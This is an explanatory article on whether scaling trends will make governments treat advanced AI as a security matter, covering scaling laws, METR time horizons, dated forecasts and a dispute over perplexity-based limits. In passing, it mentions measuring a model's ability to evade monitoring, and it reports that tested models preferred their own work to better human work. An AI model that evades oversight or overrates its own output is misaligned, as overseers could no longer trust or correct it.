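# Scaling Trends and the Recognition of Advanced AI as a National-Security Matter

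## The claim that scaling will make AI a security matter

The scaling argument about AI and national security is the view that steady growth in the resources behind AI systems will soon force governments, companies and the public to treat AI as a security matter. It took shape after 2020, mostly among researchers at American AI companies and people close to them. It combines a technical trend, that larger systems built with more computers perform better, with a forecast of how people in authority will react once the systems are good enough.

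These models are large files of numbers that are set through training. Software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a sizeable share of the public internet. Further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and finishing tasks. Training takes computing power, often called "compute", which engineers measure by counting the additions and multiplications in a training run. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

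Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines it as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, which is close to how most people in this debate use the term. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans.

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month fictional scenario of the near future, gives an example in which training a model to write code and browse the web on its own also makes it a good hacker, so a company that wants the first ability tends to get the second.

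### The links of the argument

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training inputs keep growing: companies go on multiplying the computing power they use, and researchers go on finding methods that get more out of each unit of it.
2. Capability follows, in a way that forecasters can roughly anticipate.
3. Capability alters national power or public safety, because at some level of skill a model changes what an army, a spy agency or a terrorist can do.
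4. Governments notice, and start to handle AI as a security matter.
5. Companies outside the AI industry, and the public, come to the same view.

Charts of computing power and test scores show how inputs and capability have grown, but not how officials or voters will respond. A reader could accept every chart and still doubt that a government will notice in time, or expect it to treat AI as an industry to promote or a threat to jobs rather than as a security matter. The claim also requires every link in the chain to hold. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance.

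*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the fullest account of how officials will come to see AI as a security matter. It expects events to persuade them, rather than charts of scaling trends, and compares the process to the early response to Covid. Aschenbrenner recalls that in late February 2020 it already seemed clear where the Covid curve was heading, but almost nobody took it seriously. Within weeks, the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects that AI revenues and share prices will draw attention, and that scientists and executives will gradually agree that AGI is close. He also expects the first frightening demonstrations along the way, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that breaks into critical systems by itself. The US government would then respond late and clumsily, but on an enormous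 scale.

The claim has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the strong version, officials recognize the security stakes ahead of time from the scaling curves alone. In the weak version, only specialists find the curves persuasive, and everyone else waits for something they can see. Aschenbrenner describes the weak version, despite the tone of his essay, and *AI 2027* does too. In its scenario, officials briefed on a new model care most about its skill at cyberwarfare, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team only after China steals the model.

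Aschenbrenner's choice of precedents is somewhat suspect, because in both of his main examples, Covid and the atomic bomb, the American state did eventually commit vast resources to the problem. Elsewhere in the essay he cites climate treaties to show how badly international agreements can go, but he does not consider what they imply for his own forecast. Climate scientists have had good trend data for decades, and no mobilisation on the scale of 1942 or 2020 has followed.

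The last step in the argument, that recognition will spread from governments to everyone else, is the least developed. On his first page, Aschenbrenner describes executives adding zeros to spending plans in boardrooms, but recognising an investment is not the same as recognising a danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the public to lag because people outside the companies already see new abilities months late, and once AI speeds up research, a delay of a few months will hide far more progress. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, a few hundred company staff and officials know what the best model can do. The public first hears of its latest successor when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The resulting anger pushes Congress and the White House to tighten their control, so the public influences the government as well as following it.

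### Three grades of recognition

Whether an institution or a population has "woken up" to AI as a security matter depends on which of three grades of recognition is required. The first is mention, where people name AI as a concern. The second is priority, where they rank it above competing concerns. The third is action, where funding, rules or organisation change. The table gives one indicator for each grade and each group.

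| | Mention | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | An official threat assessment names advanced AI | Leaders rank AI above most other dangers on their list | A legislature votes money, or an agency issues a binding rule, on security grounds |
| Corporate boards | The annual report lists AI among the company's risks | Directors place AI at or near the top of their ranked risks | The board puts a committee or officer in charge of AI risk, with a budget |
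| The public | People say AI worries them when a pollster asks | People name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem | People give money, join organisations or change their vote over AI |

An issue can be mentioned often and still be far from a priority. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes AI as already deeply unpopular with Americans, but notes that it does not appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to voters. Pollsters call this unprompted ranking salience, and it is a better guide to what politicians will feel obliged to do than whether people say they dislike something when asked.

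The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reported in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most of its respondents, many of them serving in the US government, expect AGI-like systems within a few years. This is good evidence that the belief is held well beyond San Francisco's AI industry. It is weaker evidence that governments recognize AI as a security matter, since an official can privately expect AGI while the department's budget stays unchanged.

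The grades do not always come in order. The United States acted in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Two years later, on McGuire's account, AI policy did not matter in the presidential election. An action can also have mixed motives. A government that wanted to hold back Chinese industry in general might have written much the same rule without having any view about scaling.

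### From the scaling results to "Situational Awareness"

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power grow. They fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the curve. A company could now use these to estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the error before paying for it. The result concerned errors in predicting text, and other people turned it into a claim about the security of states several years later.

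People who make this claim were emboldened partly by the doubters' poor record. Aschenbrenner's favourite example is MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When researchers released it in 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 5 percent. Professional forecasters expected modest gains by the following summer, but by then the best models solved half, and by 2024 they solved over 90 percent. Aschenbrenner says the people who got this right had simply trusted the trendlines. But the researchers who built MATH were also relying on a trend when they wrote that increasing budgets and model sizes would be an impractical way to solve such problems "if scaling trends continue". The episode supports a general expectation of fast progress more than any particular way of extrapolating from trends.

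Political forecasts also appeared early. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, it correctly anticipated chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping export controls on AI chips, which the government imposed about a year later. That assessment comes from Kokotajlo's own team, but the export controls are easy to check.

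Before 2023, people hesitated to be associated with the topic of AGI. That year, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Senate held hearings, world leaders met at a summit on AI safety, and the leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Aschenbrenner wrote that after a couple more years like 2023, the range of politically acceptable ideas would be "blown completely open".

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that by his account he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He published his 165-page essay online that June. Its title is a military and business term for understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan. He wrote that perhaps "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco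 and the AI companies, had that understanding of AI, and that the world would soon wake up. Fortune (2025) wrote that he seemed to most readers to come out of nowhere, in a profile that also covered the AI hedge fund he launched alongside the essay. Because of the fund, his income has depended on his being roughly right about the economics of AI, which gives him a reason to think hard about the subject and also to sound certain.

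*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might build and secure a superintelligence programme, credits Leopold Aschenbrenner and his essay *Situational Awareness* with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream. Its researchers spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended such a project for AGI. *AI 2027* followed in April 2025, and Vice President JD Vance mentioned it publicly.

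This makes the claim hard to test. Aschenbrenner insists that his main point is descriptive and that the government will take charge whether or not it should. But if officials act because they have read Aschenbrenner, a written argument has persuaded them, and whether the growth in capability would have done so remains untested. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they could still create one.

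### The forecasts and their dates

Most writing about AI and security is too vague to be proven wrong. Aschenbrenner at least attached dates to his predictions, as did Kokotajlo's team and, for the public, McGuire.

| Forecast | When | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party | Within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2025 to June 2026 | Aschenbrenner |
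| China's leader commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise Chinese AI research | Mid-2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| The Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading AI company for cyber work, data analysis and research; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | "Around 26/27 or so" | Aschenbrenner |
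| AI rises from fifth to second on the US administration's list of priorities | February 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| The leading AI company has a net approval of −35 points (25 percent approve, 60 percent disapprove) | July 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem; Congress issues subpoenas; the government joins a committee overseeing the leading company | October 2027 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
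| Some form of US government AGI project exists | 2027 or 2028 | Aschenbrenner |
| AI policy is the most important issue in the US presidential election | November 2028 | McGuire |

The government project is Aschenbrenner's central forecast, but it is hard to score because he varies its date and, even more, its description. He dates it both "by 27/28" and "late 26/27/28". In the full version, the leading companies merge, Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. But he also says that the project need not look like nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the companies joining more or less voluntarily. A large defence contract in 2027 would therefore satisfy a generous reading of the forecast but not a strict one. A fair test should give most weight to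 the merger and the secure site, because those would be surprising.

The warning about leaks has a different problem, which is that an outsider could hardly tell whether it had come true. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes two assets. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and he thought stealing them mattered little in 2024. Algorithmic secrets are the methods behind the next generation of models, such as new uses of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and of synthetic data. He expected these to leak within 12 to 24 months, though he first says that this will happen and a little later that it "may well" happen without better security. A method can leave a company in one employee's head, and a rival who turns up with something similar may have invented it independently. The chapter also quotes the investor Marc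 Andreessen's assumption that China had already penetrated all the American labs, which would mean the leak was no longer a future event. Aschenbrenner also predicts that the national-security establishment will count the leak as its greatest regret before the decade is out, and that will eventually be easier to check.

*AI 2027* is more exact, partly because a fictional scenario needs specific details. Its numbers illustrate one possible path. Its creators' notes describe the scenario as something like their single most likely course of events, though their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. They considered the scenario much better grounded through the end of 2026 than after it, and thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly come five times faster or slower.

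*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, or as high as 84 percent under other ways of averaging. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The review covered only 2025, when the scenario's events mainly concern technology and business; Washington and voters react later. If recognition keeps pace with capability, the 65 percent rate would move the events of October 2027 to early 2029. That assumption is disputed, and the timing of a leak or an accident need not follow progress on benchmarks.

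Forecasters who attract attention with a precise date also take a political risk. If the date slips, officials who feel misled may discount the next warning, even if it is a better one. When one of the scenario's creators pushed back the expected date of AGI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He added that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been sold the scenario in the first place.

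Critics have mostly challenged the technical half of the argument. In August 2024, Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed far more scrutiny. A prediction market is the best source for doubt about the political half that is as precise as Aschenbrenner's forecast. Traders in such a market buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* takes its question directly from Aschenbrenner's text and interprets it strictly. Among other things, it requires that the core research team move to a secure location and that "a few hundred researchers" mean at least 200. Traders put the probability of a project that meets the conditions by the end of 2028 at 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance that there will be none.

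## How scaling curves are turned into forecasts of capability

Any forecast of a government AGI project depends on a forecast of AI capabilities. Most people who forecast capabilities start with a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the inputs used in training. They estimate how quickly those inputs will grow, then infer what abilities the lower error will bring. The formula is by far the best tested part of this method.

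### The formulas for prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers score the model by its loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a large body of text. The loss on a single token is 1.39 if the model gave it a one-in-four chance, and zero if the model was certain of it.

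Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that loss falls with compute along a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used for training, assuming engineers choose the best model size for that amount of compute. C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). Its value depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.05, determines how fast the loss falls as compute increases.

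Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. Increasing it a hundredfold lowers the loss by 21 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar formulas for model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute trend held over a 100-million-fold range.

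"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a model should be five times larger but train on only twice as much text. The paper's equations showed that this could not continue indefinitely. At about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss achievable with so little text.

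Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the earlier advice after training more than 400 models, concluding that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier advice to data from early in training runs, before the models had settled, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3.

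Hoffmann's team also wrote the loss as a floor plus two penalties:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because what people write is never fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at about 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. On those estimates, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, so further scaling could remove at most about 0.25.

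Even that small remaining room for improvement may matter, because Kaplan's team had already suggested that the distance to the floor is the more meaningful number and that a small reduction in it might bring a large gain in ability. Forecasters would therefore like to know exactly where the floor is, but they don't. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputes the estimated constants and their confidence intervals. There is also no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats this as an open question. Without an explanation, nobody can work out in advance where the pattern will stop.

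### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner used effective compute to get from loss to ability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from more efficient methods. If researchers find a method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

He estimated that companies add about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) each year by buying more and better chips, and that researchers add another half through better methods. Together these make a factor of ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He compared the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that another increase of similar size should produce another step of similar size, bringing models to roughly the level of an AI researcher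 around 2027.

Aschenbrenner also added "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using the ability it already has. A model may do better if it can reason at length before it answers, use a computer, or work as an agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself. He expected large gains from unhobbling, though he had no trend line for them comparable to the one for compute.

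In the 2020 formula, 10,000 times the compute lowers the loss by 37 percent. The link between that reduction and the gap between a high-school student and a researcher is an analogy with what happened between 2019 and 2023, not an equation. That period is a single case, and the school grades are Aschenbrenner's impression of the models rather than a measurement.

His inputs hold up better. Public records of training runs up to 2024 showed frontier training compute growing four to five times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is faster than he assumed. He also assumed that better methods add half an order of magnitude a year, which means the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven months. Statistical estimates of that halving time for language models range from 2 to 22 months, so his figure is plausible but weakly supported. A more recent check comes from the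 NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. By some measures, methods there have become about 700 times more efficient since GPT-2, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The contest's models are tiny, though at least one method that entrants invented has since spread widely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than in absolute compute. If so, a forecaster who counts only chips will miss much of that acceleration.

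### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long a skilled person takes on each. It then runs a model on the same tasks many times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The model may need only minutes for such a task, but its work still needs supervision because it fails about half the time.

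When METR plots horizons against release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, the points lie near a straight line. That is exponential growth:

H = H₀ × 2^(t / T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. METR's original estimate of T was seven months, which means horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling faster with newer models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR later added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. With these revisions, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2025, or tenfold growth in a year. Progress on cyber tasks, which matter most for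 security, looked slower at the time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

Recent progress has been faster than even professional forecasters expected. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

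She did not take the 12 hours literally. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, at the top of its measurable range, according to an Anthropic text that 53AI reposted. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

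So METR now relies on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the model's results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was somewhat uncertain.

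Forecasters often ask when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a working month. Reaching it from one hour takes about 7.4 doublings. The table shows how many months it takes to reach 167 hours from different starting points, including the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and both ends of its confidence interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
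|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52 | 30 | 26 |
| 5.3 hours (low end for Opus 4.6) | 35 | 20 | 17 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 9 | 5 | 5 |

For a single model, measured by the same people on the same day, the estimate ranges from five months to nearly three years. A government that takes two years to set up an agency could therefore have enough time or too little.

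The straight line may also mislead because METR's method assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than short ones, but elsewhere the assumption nearly held. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses the easier range can seem to leap ahead without having improved much, so quick doublings there are weak evidence that later doublings will also be quick.

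The acceleration does show up in other measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on the index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's horizons began growing about 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the acceleration is real, although a flaw common to AI benchmarks could distort both.

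A change of method can give a one-time boost that forecasters mistake for a permanent rate of growth when they extend a trend line. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute and could no longer expand faster than everything else.

### Lower error and useful work

In 2020, Kaplan's team recognized the weak point in forecasting capability from loss curves. They wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss leads to better performance on real language tasks, and that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes. They compared this to economic growth, where the steady total doesn't show which technologies produce it.

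For security, a model's specific abilities matter more than its average performance. An intelligence agency cannot tell from a predicted loss of 0.8 whether next year's model will be able to break into a power grid. Once a model has been trained, people can compare its loss with its abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's test data began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The remark is fair, and it applies equally to people who expected little and people who expected a lot.

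Benchmarks close part of the gap because they test abilities directly, but models can do well on them and still disappoint an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard the organisation expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, so the index did not reflect a difference that an employer would notice at once. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

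The tasks and standards of one organisation are a narrow sample, and Epoch AI's work relies heavily on judgement, which companies find hard to train for because no program can score it. An attempted break-in, by contrast, either works or fails, so a company can let a model practise hacking thousands of times with automatic scoring. Poor results at writing research reports are therefore a weak reason to worry less about cyberattacks, where the benchmarks are probably closer to real attacks.

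### Kannegieter's objection and the record since 2024

Aschenbrenner's count relies on many assumptions, as Kannegieter objected in Lawfare. It holds only if companies keep finding money and electricity for larger training runs and do not run out of training text, and if the gains from reasoning and tools arrive on time.

If training clusters keep growing at the rate Aschenbrenner projects, the largest one in 2030 will cost more than a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production. He accepted that growth would have to slow after that, and concluded that AGI would probably come this decade or else take much longer. A delay of a few years in building power stations could therefore push the last orders of magnitude of growth into the slower period and set AGI back by more than a few years.

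The supply of text limits how far training can scale. Training compute grows with the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens. Aschenbrenner expects chips to provide a hundred times more raw compute over four years, which would require ten times more text under Hoffmann's rule. Companies can respond by using synthetic data, improving their methods, or moving compute into reinforcement learning.

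Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to stall for a time. OpenAI's published losses, all measured on the same set of its own code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that they then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5, a much larger model. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning.

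A reader of Kannegieter who doubted in 2024 that pretraining would keep improving at its old pace would have been right about OpenAI for more than a year. But that reader would have been badly wrong to conclude that abilities would stall too, since time horizons grew faster than ever in those months. Aschenbrenner was about right on the speed of progress, but most of that progress came from the part of his forecast for which he had no curve.

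Pretraining progress then sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and placed the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining had not reached its limit.

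Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. The test data is all code, and recent models train more on code than their predecessors did. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concedes that its test set is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), reports that losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell together across models that anyone can download, which is some reassurance that testing only on code isn't misleading. Even so, the steep part of OpenAI's curve covers less than a year.

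### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI released these figures to make a proposal. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model that did well at mathematics.

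Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November 2026 that the intelligence of modern models comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that the other stages of training make use of what is already there. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is the natural measure to track. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models reaches an agreed milestone. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people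 AI can get* (2026).

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the 2026 pace, or about three years at the 2022 to 2025 pace. Pachocki's suggestion of another avalanche of pretraining advances as early as 2027 therefore fits much better if the recent bend in the curve is real and lasts.

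Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The comparison below uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal index of capability.

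| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

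Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could change their measured loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test, and would have a reason to shift compute into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall but not how low they are. Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, since the trend across one company's models over time is already informative.

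Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Progress outside pretraining thus accounted for about 52 percent of the total, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a real cap would also put more effort into improvements outside pretraining, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

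The two companies disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements from the start, and Kaplan offered to work on shared ones. Kaplan's list covers overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Measures of evasion and research speedup are much closer to what a security official would want to know than any loss curve, but neither yet has a formula with a record like that of the 2020 formula.

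## What makes a technology strategic, and whether frontier AI qualifies

A technology is strategic when it matters so much to national power that a state will not leave it to the market alone. Whether frontier AI qualifies depends on more than how capable the models are. Even if models can soon finish a month of skilled work unaided, governments might leave them to the companies that sell them, as they do with most useful inventions.

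### Ding and Dafoe's test

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, found that many scholars and officials had given up on defining the word "strategic" and relied on gut feeling. They proposed a formula instead:

Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is how useful an asset is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so buyers and sellers ignore it and the market supplies too much or too little. Nationalization here means how far the externality helps or hurts one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

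Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them scores near zero overall. Infantry platoons can't do without M240 machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the guns don't need a head of government's attention. Basic medical research has large externalities, but it also scores low because its benefits soon reach every country. The formula measures how much attention an asset needs from the top of the state, beyond what companies and individual military services already give it, so even a very dangerous asset can score low. Nuclear weapons may be an example, because the states that own them already take the costs and benefits into account.

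Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Cumulative externalities come from high barriers to entry. Chinese companies still lagged in aircraft engines in 2020, despite state support, because research is expensive and the skills take long practice to acquire. Infrastructure externalities are benefits that spread through an economy, as when American railways made large-scale manufacturing and national food markets possible. Dependency externalities arise when a foreign supplier, or an enemy, can cut off something essential. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrate, and the British blockade in the First World War kept it from reaching German explosives makers.

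The formula is a guide to what governments should notice, which can differ from what they do notice. During its rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, the United States treated too much as strategic in one case and missed a real dependence in another. In 1986 it treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, defence officials overlooked Avtex, an apparel company that was the only producer of the rayon fibres used in missiles and rockets. They could have found this dependence earlier, but they noticed it only when Avtex shocked them by announcing in November 1988 that it was closing.

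### The three factors in frontier AI

Importance is the easiest factor to grant for frontier AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives an example from Los Alamos, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, need a year to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, the problem that protects much of today's encryption. That comes to about $1.4 million for an idea that is unlikely to work. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all will fail, but a program can check each one with little computation, so a single success is enough.

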